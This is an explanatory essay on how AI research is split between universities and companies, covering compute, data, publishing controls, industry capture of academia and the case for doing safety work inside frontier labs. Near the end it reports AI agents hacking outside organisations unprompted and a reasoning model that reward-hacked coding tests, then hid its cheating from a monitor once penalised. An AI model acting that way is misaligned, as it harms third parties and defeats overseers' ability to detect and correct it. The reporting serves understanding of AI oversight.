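# The divide between academic and industrial AI researchers over compute, data and profit

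## How universities and companies fund, run and publish AI research

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is the study and building of computer systems that do things people associate with human intelligence, such as recognising faces, translating text or writing programs. Universities and companies do most of it. Universities pay their researchers from tuition, public money and grants, and judge them largely by what they publish. Companies pay theirs from sales and investors' capital, and expect the work to lead eventually to something they can sell. The two groups attend the same conferences and read each other's papers, and they often trained in the same departments. Universities write most of the papers, but companies build nearly all of the most prominent AI systems.

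### Compute, data and models

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Developers train a network by repeatedly giving it examples, measuring its errors and adjusting the weights to reduce those errors. Llama 3.1-405B, a language model from Meta, has 405 billion weights. Meta published them, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model, alter it and study its internal workings. Researchers call such a model open-weight.

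Compute is the computing power used to train and run a model. Researchers measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or by the number of chips and the hours they run. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of more than 3,500 models, classes a model as large-scale if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second. At that peak rate, one chip would take a little over three years to reach the threshold, and a thousand chips would take a little over a day.

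Training data are the examples from which a model learns. According to Stanford HAI's annual statistical review of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*, the leading language models learn from tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Deployment data are records of how people use a released model and how it behaves, such as a chatbot's log of questions, replies and complaints. Anyone can collect text from the public web, but only the company that runs a service holds its logs. *The Future of Computing Research* (Boules, Douglas and colleagues, 2016) described the same imbalance before chatbots became important, when Facebook could observe its users and carmakers could record human driving, but academics could get little of that data.

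Outsiders usually use a company's model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the company's servers and receive answers. A psychologist can give a chatbot ten thousand questionnaires this way and study the replies, but cannot inspect the model's weights or training data and may not learn that the company has since changed the model. Stanford HAI found that API access was the most common form of release among prominent models in 2025, covering 45 of 95. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 and made it open source for four.

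### The norms of academic science

Discussions of what universities expect of scientists usually start with *The Normative Structure of Science* (Merton, 1942), an essay in which the American sociologist Robert Merton set out four norms. Merton inferred these norms, which were not formally codified, from scientists' habits, their writings and their anger when a colleague broke the rules.

Merton called the norm of sharing results "communism", in quotation marks, though later writers often prefer "communality". Under this norm, a discovery belongs to the scientific community and the discoverer keeps only the credit, which is why scientists fight so bitterly over who was first. Merton's example of secrecy, the opposite of the norm, was Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century chemist and physicist whose colleagues admired his talent but faulted him for leaving important findings unpublished.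 Merton also saw that the norm clashes with private ownership of technology, and quoted an American court ruling that an inventor "may withhold the knowledge of it from the public."

Universalism, or impersonal judgement, means that scientists should test a claim by criteria fixed in advance, regardless of the author's nationality, religion or employer. Organised scepticism means that they should withhold belief until the evidence and logic have passed scrutiny, even on matters where a church, government or business would prefer deference.

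Merton's norm of disinterestedness works through control by peers. Fellow experts can check a result, so a false claim is likely to harm its author more than it helps. Merton found no satisfactory evidence that scientists are better people than others, and he did not think they were. He added that peer control weakens when scientists deal mainly with lay people, who cannot tell sound claims from false ones. When a company announces a model's abilities to customers who cannot examine it, the situation is closer to this than to two physicists checking each other's measurements.

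Universities rely on grants, tenure and peer review to maintain these norms. A public agency or foundation awards a grant after other scientists have assessed the proposal, and it expects findings from the researcher instead of a product. Boules and colleagues reported in 2016 that one directorate of the National Science Foundation funded 87% of computing research in the United States. Tenure is a permanent post that a university can withdraw only for serious cause. Professors usually earn it after several years, based on their publications and the opinion of outside experts, and it protects them if they then publish something unwelcome. In peer review, a journal or conference asks experts in the field for advice on whether to publish a paper, often without telling them who wrote it. Peer review is the most organised form of scepticism, and BITSS's *Merton's norms and the Scientific Ethos*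 also treats it as a sign of universalism.

Tenure does not cover the doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers who do much of the work. Peer review also misses a good deal of AI research. Stanford HAI counted about 62,500 AI publications in 2024 on preprint servers, where researchers post papers before review or without it, roughly as many as at conferences. Researchers share their work openly on these servers, but their peers scrutinise it only after it is posted.

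Companies also fund academic research. In the 2016 survey that Boules and colleagues drew on, nearly three-quarters of respondents reported some industry sponsorship and half reported paid consulting, although the sample may have favoured people with such ties. A contract specifies tasks and deliverables, and its meetings and milestones can leave too little time for the extra experiments that a publishable paper needs. An unrestricted gift leaves the academic free to publish everything, and the company hopes to benefit by using the results quickly. Boules and colleagues reported a perception that such gifts were becoming smaller and rarer, but had no data on the trend.

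### What governs a company researcher

Product plans shape a company researcher's problems and timetable from the start. *Google's Hybrid Approach to Research* (Spector, Norvig and Petrov, 2012) described how Google joins research to product development. In an example from Google relayed by the blogger ezyang (2012), an academic who builds a computer system need only show that the idea works, while Google has to handle even very rare hardware faults because real users will encounter them.

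Companies set release dates in response to competition. Google announced its Gemini 3.5 Pro model in May 2026 and promised to release it the following month, but missed both that target and another in mid-July (Fortune, 2026). A team that is behind schedule has little time for research questions that will not help the release.

Companies decide whether to publish their research. According to ezyang, Google staff debated whether a paper on MapReduce, the company's method for spreading a computation over many machines, would help competitors before Google published it. Google has said that publishing lets its staff learn from the wider scientific community, and that testing an idea in a real product often makes for a stronger paper. Publishing also helps companies hire, since researchers who may want to change jobs later need a public record.

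The approval process can change what a paper says. Dave and Dastin, reporting for Reuters in 2020, found that researchers had softened one paper's reference to mistakes by Google Translate after company reviewers asked them to. Researchers and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails over another paper, on how AI models can leak personal data.

Publishing research became harder in 2025 at DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. The Financial Times interviewed seven current and former research scientists there, and Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes its report. DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth releasing. Three former researchers said the laboratory was most reluctant to share work that rivals could exploit or that made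 its Gemini model look bad. In The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), start-up founder Anita Schjøll Abildgaard objected to the restrictions and doubted that DeepMind would now release a project like AlphaFold, its widely used system for predicting protein structures, so readily.

Meta made a similar change at its Fundamental AI Research laboratory (FAIR), which had a strong tradition of open work. In *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir*, Huang and Weinberg cited two people who said that FAIR's papers now had to pass an additional review. Meta disputed the wider claim that it wanted less publishing. heise's *FAIR* quoted a Meta spokesperson as saying that the company had not prevented researchers from publishing. Most of these accounts rest on unnamed staff, so the exact rules are uncertain, but there is no serious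 doubt that company approval exists and can delay or change a paper.

Companies can restrict what researchers say as well as what they publish. Some London employees of Google DeepMind have contracts that forbid them to criticise Google even after they leave, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). Google said that it does not enforce the restriction against former employees and has changed its terms for new ones. The employees want the clause removed from existing contracts too, because they are still unsure what they may say despite an executive's assurance.

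Company researchers also have no equivalent of tenure, so they risk much more than a tenured professor when they criticise their employer. In October 2026, three safety researchers dismissed by OpenAI said that their dismissals could discourage colleagues from raising concerns and working with independent experts, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026). This is their side of a dispute, and it does not establish why OpenAI dismissed them.

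Technology companies pay researchers partly in shares, which the researchers come to own over several years if they stay. Researchers who publish a finding that hurts the company may therefore reduce their wealth, and those who leave early give up the shares they do not yet own. OODA Loop noted analysts' concern that Meta's fast-rising stock-based pay could reduce shareholders' returns. Executives owe duties to shareholders, in forms that differ between companies, and have to weigh the benefits of publishing a method against the advantage a rival may gain from it.

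### From two graphics cards to nine-figure training runs

Industry and universities both built AI tools in the 1950s, and in the 1980s nearly every major American corporation had an AI group working on or with expert systems, programs that reason from hand-written rules. Work (2016) recounted this history in *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning*, as background to interviews with twelve researchers, and described cycles of promise and disappointment in which governments and companies withdrew their money. Work also cited the historian Steven Shapin's argument that science has never been free of financial and commercial concerns. Still, academia and industry shared AI research fairly evenly until the early 2000s, according to Eastwood's summary, in *Study*, of a 2023 article in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson.

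The turning point came in 2012 at the University of Toronto, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and their supervisor Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network in ImageNet, a contest in which programs label photographs. The network's five best guesses missed the correct label 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The three had trained their network for about six days on two graphics cards made for video games.

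Companies saw the commercial value at once. In 2013 Google bought the small firm that the three had formed, and Hinton began to divide his time between Google and Toronto. In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London start-up, for between $400 million and $600 million, according to press reports. Partly in response to this concentration, a group of technology investors and researchers started OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. They argued that freedom from financial obligations would let it focus on public benefit.

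The cost of training made that position hard to maintain. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design used in today's language models, and developers found that transformers kept improving as they were made larger. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money for computing. Its GPT-3 model of 2020 took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, several hundred thousand times as many as the Toronto network. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million.

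Public funding did not keep pace with industry spending. American agencies outside the Department of Defense allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research in 2021. Eastwood noted that Google had spent the same amount on DeepMind alone in 2019. Almost any department can afford two graphics cards, but a $100 million training run would have taken a fifteenth of those agencies' combined allocation.

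### Institutions in between

Several kinds of organisation are neither clearly academic nor clearly industrial. Nonprofit laboratories such as the Allen Institute for AI train models and publish far more about them than companies do. According to Stanford HAI, the institute's OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, mainly because its data was carefully selected and cleaned. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute employ their own scientists and test companies' models before and after release.

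Outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, test models for dangerous abilities. They depend on the companies for access and sometimes work inside them. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what such evaluators publish, although both companies had publicly endorsed editorial independence. The companies feared exposing trade secrets. Whatever the companies' motives, information they regard as valuable property can also be what an outsider needs to judge a model's risk.

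Some professors also work for companies, which makes it harder to separate academic from industrial research. Hinton after 2013 is the best-known case. A professor may keep a university post and students while working part of the week for a company, or take leave to work there full-time. Their papers can list both employers, so a statistician who sorts research by sector has to decide where to count them.

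### Counting notable models

The most quoted figure about the divide comes from Stanford HAI, which counted 95 notable models for 2025. Companies produced 87 of them (91.6%), academia produced one, five were collaborations between the two, and two came from other organisations. OpenAI accounted for 19, Google for 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba for 11.

The data come from Epoch AI, whose staff choose the models by hand. Under the documentation that Epoch AI publishes, a model is notable if it meets any one of these tests:

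- more than 5,000 citations (Epoch's dataset page gives 1,000)
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
- more than one million monthly users
- the best performance of its time, normally on a recognised benchmark
- historical significance
- equal importance in the judgement of Epoch's staff

Two of these tests favour companies because they depend on spending and customer numbers. The citation test could favour academics, but hardly for 2025, because Stanford HAI took its snapshot on 12 February 2026, when papers from the previous year had had little time to collect thousands of citations. Epoch also adds prominent releases within days and lesser-known ones sometimes months later, so the academic figure may rise a little. None of this could plausibly close a gap of 87 to one, but the figure is a much better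 measure of who releases prominent models than of who contributes ideas. Epoch, for example, excludes a paper on how performance scales with compute in board games because its models were small and did not aim to set a record. Universities can easily afford research of that kind. The count can also miss models that companies keep for internal use.

Academia publishes far more AI papers than industry. Among 2024 papers with known author affiliations, Stanford HAI attributed 68.1% to academia, 12.4% to government institutions, 11.5% to industry and 4.6% to nonprofits. Paper counts reveal little about quality, but academia also led among the year's 100 most-cited papers, while industry's number fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. Companies may be publishing less of their best work. The count of six also understates their contribution because it excludes papers written jointly with universities.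 Google alone contributed to seven of the 100.

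## The view that companies now steer academic AI research

Some scholars believe that universities' dependence on technology companies has already compromised academic research. They call the problem capture, meaning that an industry steers, intentionally or not, the questions, results or experts of the field that studies it. The best-known version of the argument is *The Steep Cost of Capture* (Whittaker, 2021), an essay by Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who now leads the non-profit behind the Signal messaging app. Whittaker argued that the previous decade's AI advances came mainly from data and compute that a few companies controlled, rather than from fundamental breakthroughs in technique. Academics who want to work on this kind of AI need those companies' resources, so the companies gain influence over what universities study and what the public learns about AI.

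Whittaker probably understated the role of new techniques, since the transformer was a real invention. But the argument still holds, because a laboratory without its own chips has to get them from someone else, however good its ideas are.

### How dependence could become influence

Funding is the easiest form of dependence to count. For *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) searched the websites and CVs of computer science professors at Berkeley, MIT, Stanford and the University of Toronto for grants and awards from 14 large technology companies. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had received company money at some point. Among professors who had published on AI ethics, 19 of 33 (58%) had received it. The number rises to 32 of 33 if past jobs, internships, consulting and company support during graduate training are also counted.

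Abdalla and Abdalla found too little information on another 118 professors, and if none of those had taken company money, the 52% would fall to 29%. In their tables, the share of everyone working on AI who received direct funding is also 58% (48 out of 83), so there is no sign here that companies single out ethicists for grants. Abdalla and Abdalla worry that people who assess the companies' products also apply for the companies' money, and they expect applicants to adjust their proposals to suit the funder.

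Academics also depend on companies for chips and data. Cloud providers give universities free computing credits, and Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, suggested that these may steer research towards topics that suit the provider's platform. Marciniak also argued that a professor can have full academic freedom on paper and still be unable to investigate the systems that matter most. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) compared researchers' dependence on company data to a situation in which only oil and gas companies had data on how fossil fuels affect the climate, and had persuasive legal reasons to keep it private.

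Students who hope to work in industry also have some reason not to antagonise likely employers. Of the 1,883 people who earned computer science doctorates in the United States in 2023, 870 went to industry, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine.

Capture theorists do not think anyone has to give orders for this dependence to matter. Their most convincing mechanism is what philosophers of science call industrial selection, in which a company funds researchers whose honest methods already tend to give results it likes. Suppose that 100 laboratories each publish one paper a year on whether a product causes harm. Half use a method that finds harm in 20% of papers and half use one that finds it in 60%, so 40 of the 100 papers report harm. The manufacturer then gives each laboratory in the first group enough money to publish three papers a year. That group now publishes 150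 papers, of which 30 report harm, while the second group still publishes 50, of which 30 report harm. Without anyone changing a method or slanting a conclusion, the share of papers reporting harm has fallen from 40% to 30%.

A reviewer who sorted the papers by method would notice nothing odd in either group. But readers who judge a conclusion by how much of the literature supports it would be misled, and more so if the funded researchers gain prestige. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cited a case from heart medicine in which drug companies supported scientists whose methods tended to show that anti-arrhythmic drugs were safe and effective, and many of those scientists became leaders of the field. In AI, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reported that papers with Big Tech funding also attract more citations.

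Whittaker described a similar process among critics of AI. In extracts from the essay circulated by the sociologist Antonio Casilli, Whittaker accused companies of "funding and elevating their weakest critics", often AI ethics organisations that treat the industry's power as an abstract question of governance and take its current form for granted. Companies also promote their own technical remedies, such as the "bias bounty", a reward for finding biased behaviour in a system. These remedies present discrimination by AI systems as a fault in the code. Whittaker objected that they make engineers the judges of bias and exclude scholars who study the industry's power but have no computer science training.

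Companies can also influence results through the design of a study. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared two studies involving Meta. In a 2010 paper on well-being, Meta's researchers counted a benefit as statistically significant at p < 0.1, a looser threshold than the usual 0.05. A later collaboration with academics tested what happened when people left Facebook before the 2020 American election, and found 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump. The raw p-value was 0.015, but the team corrected for having tested many outcomes, which raised it to 0.076. They therefore did not treat the effect as significant, although it would have met the 2010 threshold. The correction was good practice, and different teams did the two studies more than a decade apart, so this is weak evidence of a deliberate double standard. The comparison does show that whether a result counts as significant can depend on a choice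 few readers would check.

Finally, the argument holds that a company that controls the data and pays many of the researchers can affect the evidence at each stage leading to regulation. Before a government restricts a product, someone usually has to notice a possible harm, researchers have to establish that the product causes it, and others have to show that a remedy would work at a reasonable cost. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) adds that governments and the public trust academics because academics can check claims independently of political and commercial power. If academics cannot inspect or reproduce the leading AI systems, they lose much of the basis for that trust, even if no company has influenced any paper.

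### The comparison with tobacco

Abdalla and Abdalla based their argument on the history of cigarette companies. In 1952 *Reader's Digest* brought the evidence linking smoking to lung cancer to a mass readership. Two years later the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with public health experts. They also set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later the Council for Tobacco Research, to fund independent scientists. John Hill, a public relations executive, had persuaded them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. By 1986 the council had awarded more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers.

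The council advertised its grants but hid how it chose them. Lawyers usually made the decisions. They rejected proposals that accepted that nicotine is addictive or that smoking is dangerous, and they funded research into other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. *A framework for developing an evidence-based, comprehensive tobacco control program* noted that the companies also did a great deal of research they never intended to publish. Philip Morris bought a research institute and planned regional teams of "independent" experts supervised by American lawyers, according to *A Good Personal Scientific Relationship*. Historians know this because whistleblowers and lawsuits made the companies' internal documents public. A 1998 legal settlement dissolved the council and two similar bodies, according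 to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*.

The best evidence of hidden funding in technology research comes from studies of social media. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had a tie to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X recent enough to fall under the journal's disclosure rules, but readers could identify a tie from only 20% of the papers. The most common tie was earlier collaboration with a company's employees, which is much less serious than a secret payment. A 2025 paper by the same four researchers attributed such omissions to lax habits rather than concealment.

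The company reviews that softened or held back papers at Google and DeepMind are a closer parallel to suppressed findings. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress documents to support their allegation that the company had hidden research on risks to children, including users of its virtual reality headsets. They also alleged that Meta's lawyers told researchers not to collect sensitive data on children. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

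The comparison with tobacco companies is much weaker on intent. Abdalla and Abdalla wrote that they could not prove that technology companies were trying to influence academia, because no lawsuit had produced the equivalent of the tobacco files. They also admitted that they chose tobacco partly because it provokes disgust, after early readers of their paper had become defensive. That choice may be persuasive, but it makes the argument seem stronger than the evidence about AI justifies. They conceded that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and that the harm from a recommendation algorithm is far harder to demonstrate than a death from smoking.

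AI companies also talk openly about some of the dangers of their products, whereas cigarette companies spent decades denying a danger they knew about. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Whittaker's answer, from an interview summarised in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, is that talk of future catastrophe concerns what might happen to very powerful people, while marginalised people are already being harmed. On this view, a company can draw attention away from a present danger by publicising a distant one. That is possible, but it is a less serious charge than denial and harder to test, because a company that sincerely feared a catastrophe would behave in much the same way.

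Academics studying AI are in one respect worse off than the doctors who studied smoking. Surgeons published on the link between smoking and lung cancer as early as 1939, and they could study patients without the cigarette companies' permission. A researcher who wants to know how a chatbot affects its users over several years may need logs that only the company has.

### Objections and replies

Many computer scientists answer that funding is not proof of bias. A company may support the best-known people, who would have reached the same conclusions without its money. The 2026 study of social media papers could not rule this out, because it did not establish whether prominent researchers attract industry ties or gain prominence from them. Industry ties also do not always lead researchers to agree with companies. Mohamed Abdalla had been an intern at Google, so he would count as financially associated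 with a technology company under the wider definition in *The Grey Hoodie Project*.

Capture theorists reply by pointing to other industries. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* cited a 2019 analysis of 94 publications on e-cigarettes, in which 95.1% of studies without financial conflicts of interest found potential harm, compared with 7.7% of those with tobacco industry funding. Abdalla and Abdalla answered colleagues who trusted peer review to catch any bias by noting that medical journals had peer review throughout the tobacco affair, and that health researchers never considered it a sufficient safeguard. They added that Google itself had dismissed a critical report on its academic funding because Oracle, a rival, had paid the group behind it. These replies show that company funding is a good reason for suspicion, but they cannot show how much it affects findings in AI, where a company may want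 an accurate answer about a model's faults so that it can fix them.

Others object that public funders steer research too. Federal agencies still pay for most academic computing research in the United States, and they have their own priorities. Whittaker would probably agree, since the essay's main historical parallel is the American military, which shaped university research during the Cold War and punished dissenters. Chesterman and Loy also warned that the American government had recently used research funding to enforce ideological compliance. The argument is therefore better understood as a criticism of concentrated power than as a defence of state funding. A company has a conflict of interest when the research it funds may lead to regulation of its own product, but a defence ministry that funds research on military AI is in much the same position.

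Public money may also fail to keep companies out. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* recounted that when the US National Cancer Institute tried to develop a safer cigarette, it invited tobacco representatives onto the planning committee because they knew the product. The AI Now Institute (2023), a research organisation that Whittaker co-founded, argued that the National AI Research Resource, a planned American programme of shared computing for academics, would entrench corporate control of the field.

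A third criticism draws on the history of Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. The lab contributed to at least nine Nobel Prizes, and few people think it corrupted physics. Chesterman and Loy replied that companies of that era usually did their prize-winning work with universities, at a time when there was also plenty of publicly funded basic science. Today's AI research relies more on data and compute that universities cannot get on similar terms.

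Almost any behaviour can seem to confirm the capture argument, a weakness its supporters rarely address. A company that refuses to fund its critics can be accused of silencing them, and one that does fund them can be accused of picking the weakest. Supporters need to specify what result would count against the argument. One possible test would be to give funded and unfunded researchers the same question and the same access, and see whether their conclusions differ.

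### How far to separate the two

Supporters of the argument disagree about the remedy. Bak-Coleman and colleagues asked journals to enforce disclosure by authors, reviewers and editors, and to require independent ethical approval for companies' experiments on people. They did not want a complete separation between academia and industry, because collaboration gives academics data they could not otherwise get and helps companies use academic findings. Experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) saw industry's involvement in safety and ethics research as both a problem and an opportunity.

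Abdalla and Abdalla went further. They would let companies fund work on technical problems but require anyone who claims to study how the companies' technology affects society to be financially independent of them, perhaps by moving AI ethics out of computer science departments. Climate researchers are having a similar argument. According to *When Is It Okay to Ban Research (Funding)*, more than 800 academics have signed a letter asking universities to refuse fossil fuel money for climate research.

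Refusing company money would not give academics access to company systems, however. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledged that critical work is nearly impossible unless companies open up systems they protect as trade secrets, so academics who want to do it have to accept a conflict of interest. They hoped legislation would force companies to give independent researchers access.

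## The view that risk research belongs inside the leading companies

Some researchers also think that only companies can open up the strongest AI systems, but they conclude that people who worry about those systems should work for the companies. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) made this case early and in detail. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, in 2021.

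Anthropic's founders had found that models improve predictably when developers train them with more compute and data, and they expected AI to match people at most intellectual tasks, possibly within a decade. Nobody knew how to solve the alignment problem, which is how to make such a system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Anthropic compared the difficulty to that of a chess novice trying to spot a grandmaster's bad moves. The company doubted that theory alone could solve the problem, because theorists could easily miss large dangers and focus on others that never arise. It therefore wanted to run experiments on frontier models, the most capable of their time.

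Anthropic gave four reasons why smaller models were not enough for safety research. The most serious problems might arise only in systems near human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers need to see how any method's effects change as models grow. Finally, if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to provide convincing evidence. This last reason matters most if alignment proves practically impossible, in which case Anthropic said its role would be to "sound the alarm". The company conceded that its whole view might be wrong and that building AI might have biased its judgement.

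### Why some academics joined

Anca Dragan had been a professor at Berkeley for eight years, working on alignment through robotics, when she took leave in December 2023 to direct AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. In *Optimized Misalignment* (2023), a talk to other safety researchers, Dragan said that "with capability increases", it was time to do alignment work in industry as well. According to *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, she wanted the data, compute and budget that frontier safety research needs.

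Dragan did not always share Anthropic's forecast. The Future of Life Institute's undated profile *Anca Dragan* quotes Dragan as "highly skeptical" that progress would lead to general AI soon, but worried that capable, narrow systems could have catastrophic side effects. That worry could be a good reason to join a company even if human-level AI were decades away.

In July 2026, minutes after receiving the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, University of Toronto mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety division. He had co-written a paper the year before on ways AI could lead to the deaths of most or all people. Nichols (2026) reported in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* that Tsimerman considered AI safety the most important question of our time and thought the best place for him to work on it was inside a machine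 learning laboratory. Cohen (2026) reported in *The Math Superstar Who’s Terrified of AI* that he wanted to apply the formal language and verification methods of mathematics to AI systems.

These are the reasons two people gave in public, and companies offer other attractions. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) lists better pay and possible stock options alongside data and computing resources. Tsimerman, like Dragan, took leave instead of resigning, which makes it less risky to try a company job that may disappoint.

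### What a company laboratory can study

The case for joining contains three claims that need to be tested separately. The first is that some dangers appear only in the strongest models. In July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had hacked outside organisations without being explicitly told to. Anthropic examined four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

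Researchers could not have found this fault using a model too weak to break into a real system, and no outside group had the records of those runs. But British government testers reported a separate case, so a researcher with enough access does not always need to work for the company.

Other dangers can be studied without a frontier model. Anthropic itself planned to train deception into small models too weak to do harm, so that it could isolate and study the behaviour. It had also traced part of how language models learn from the text in their prompts by analysing small ones.

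Dragan's talk gave a more theoretical example. Developers often infer what people want from their choices, using a simplified mathematical model of how people choose. Dragan's group showed that even a tiny error in the wrong place in that model can make the inferred goal catastrophically wrong. The group also found a condition under which a better model of people guarantees a better inferred goal, but Dragan thought real human behaviour probably falls just short of meeting it. This work did not require a data centre, although Dragan hoped to use large models as a source of information about human behaviour in the next stage.

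The second claim is that researchers need training runs and internal records that only companies hold. For example, in March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described monitoring one of the company's reasoning models for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. During training on programming tasks, the model sometimes found ways to pass the tests without writing a working program, and it often wrote down its plan to do so in its private reasoning. A second, weaker model could read that reasoning and catch the cheating.

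The researchers then penalised the model for writing down plans to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped mentioning it. Outsiders could not have run the experiment on that model because they could not control its training or see its full reasoning, which OpenAI hides from users. The result gave every developer a reason to avoid this seemingly obvious remedy.

Internal records are not enough to answer every question about risk, though. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research team for a time, pushed the company to share data on how people use ChatGPT. Tiku recounted that policymakers approached Mishkin at a summit in India in February 2026, and Mishkin had to explain that researchers can't tell from a worker's conversations with ChatGPT alone whether an employer is about to replace that worker with an AI agent. They also need information from employers,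 which an AI company may not have.

### Working beside the people who build the product

Third, Anthropic argued that research alone is not enough, and that an organisation also needs to know how to put new safety findings into real systems quickly. The best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers and choose the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and led alignment research there, contributed foundational work on the method, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026).

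OpenAI applied RLHF to GPT-3 in its InstructGPT project, using requests customers had sent to its API. Raters preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original, which had 175 billion. In January 2022 OpenAI made the new models the default for API customers. No university could have done this work, since OpenAI kept both GPT-3's weights and its customers' requests private.

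The idea behind RLHF came partly from universities. Dragan recalled academic work from 2015 and 2016 on learning people's goals by asking them which of two behaviours was better. RLHF is therefore strong evidence that company researchers can change a product quickly, but weak evidence that the idea for the change has to come from them.

Safety researchers who work close to the product also answer to the same managers as everyone else. Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor, set up OpenAI's Preparedness team to test models for catastrophic risks before release. The following year OpenAI moved him to research on reasoning, in what seemed a less prominent role (Palazzolo, *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*). In July 2026 the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI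 folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, called this the latest in a long line of safety departures and disbanded teams. Such a merger may bring safety researchers into decisions about a model's design earlier, but it may also leave fewer senior people whose main job is to object to a release.

Some experts have sought influence through the board instead. Zico Kolter, who also directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee, which can halt a release, according to Fortune (2025). The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. He had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and developers to make it safe. On joining, he warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near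 term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). A committee member sees less of the daily research than an employee does, but has formal power that most employees lack.

Tsimerman soon tried another arrangement too, the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which he co-founded and announced in September 2026. He would serve as its scientific director. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* that the institute has an initial $10 million from the funder Coefficient Giving and plans to bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester. The professors will learn from and work with the people developing the most advanced models.

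The institute has no affiliation with a company or university. Tsimerman explained in Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* that "we don't have the right ideas yet" to make AI safe once it surpasses human intelligence. If missing ideas are the main obstacle, mathematicians may be able to contribute a good deal from outside the companies, provided they can talk regularly to the engineers.

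### Whether a safety-minded company has to compete

Anthropic also concludes that a company that cares about safety should build frontier models itself, partly to have something to study and partly to influence the rest of the industry. Its co-founders describe a "race to the top", which TeamDay's *Inside Anthropic* summarises. Customers dislike models that invent facts or that users can easily trick into breaking their rules, so a company that fixes these faults puts pressure on its rivals to do the same. The co-founders add that other companies adopted safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's. This is evidence of influence on what rivals publish, but a written policy makes people safer only if the company keeps to it under commercial pressure. The argument is also much weaker for faults that customers never notice.

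Working in the industry may bring influence over governments as well. Stephen Casper, a Harvard professor who has vowed never to work for a Big Tech company, told Tiku that a friend on Capitol Hill claimed lawmakers prefer experts with some industry affiliation. The claim is second-hand, but it would help explain why people who want to shape policy take company jobs.

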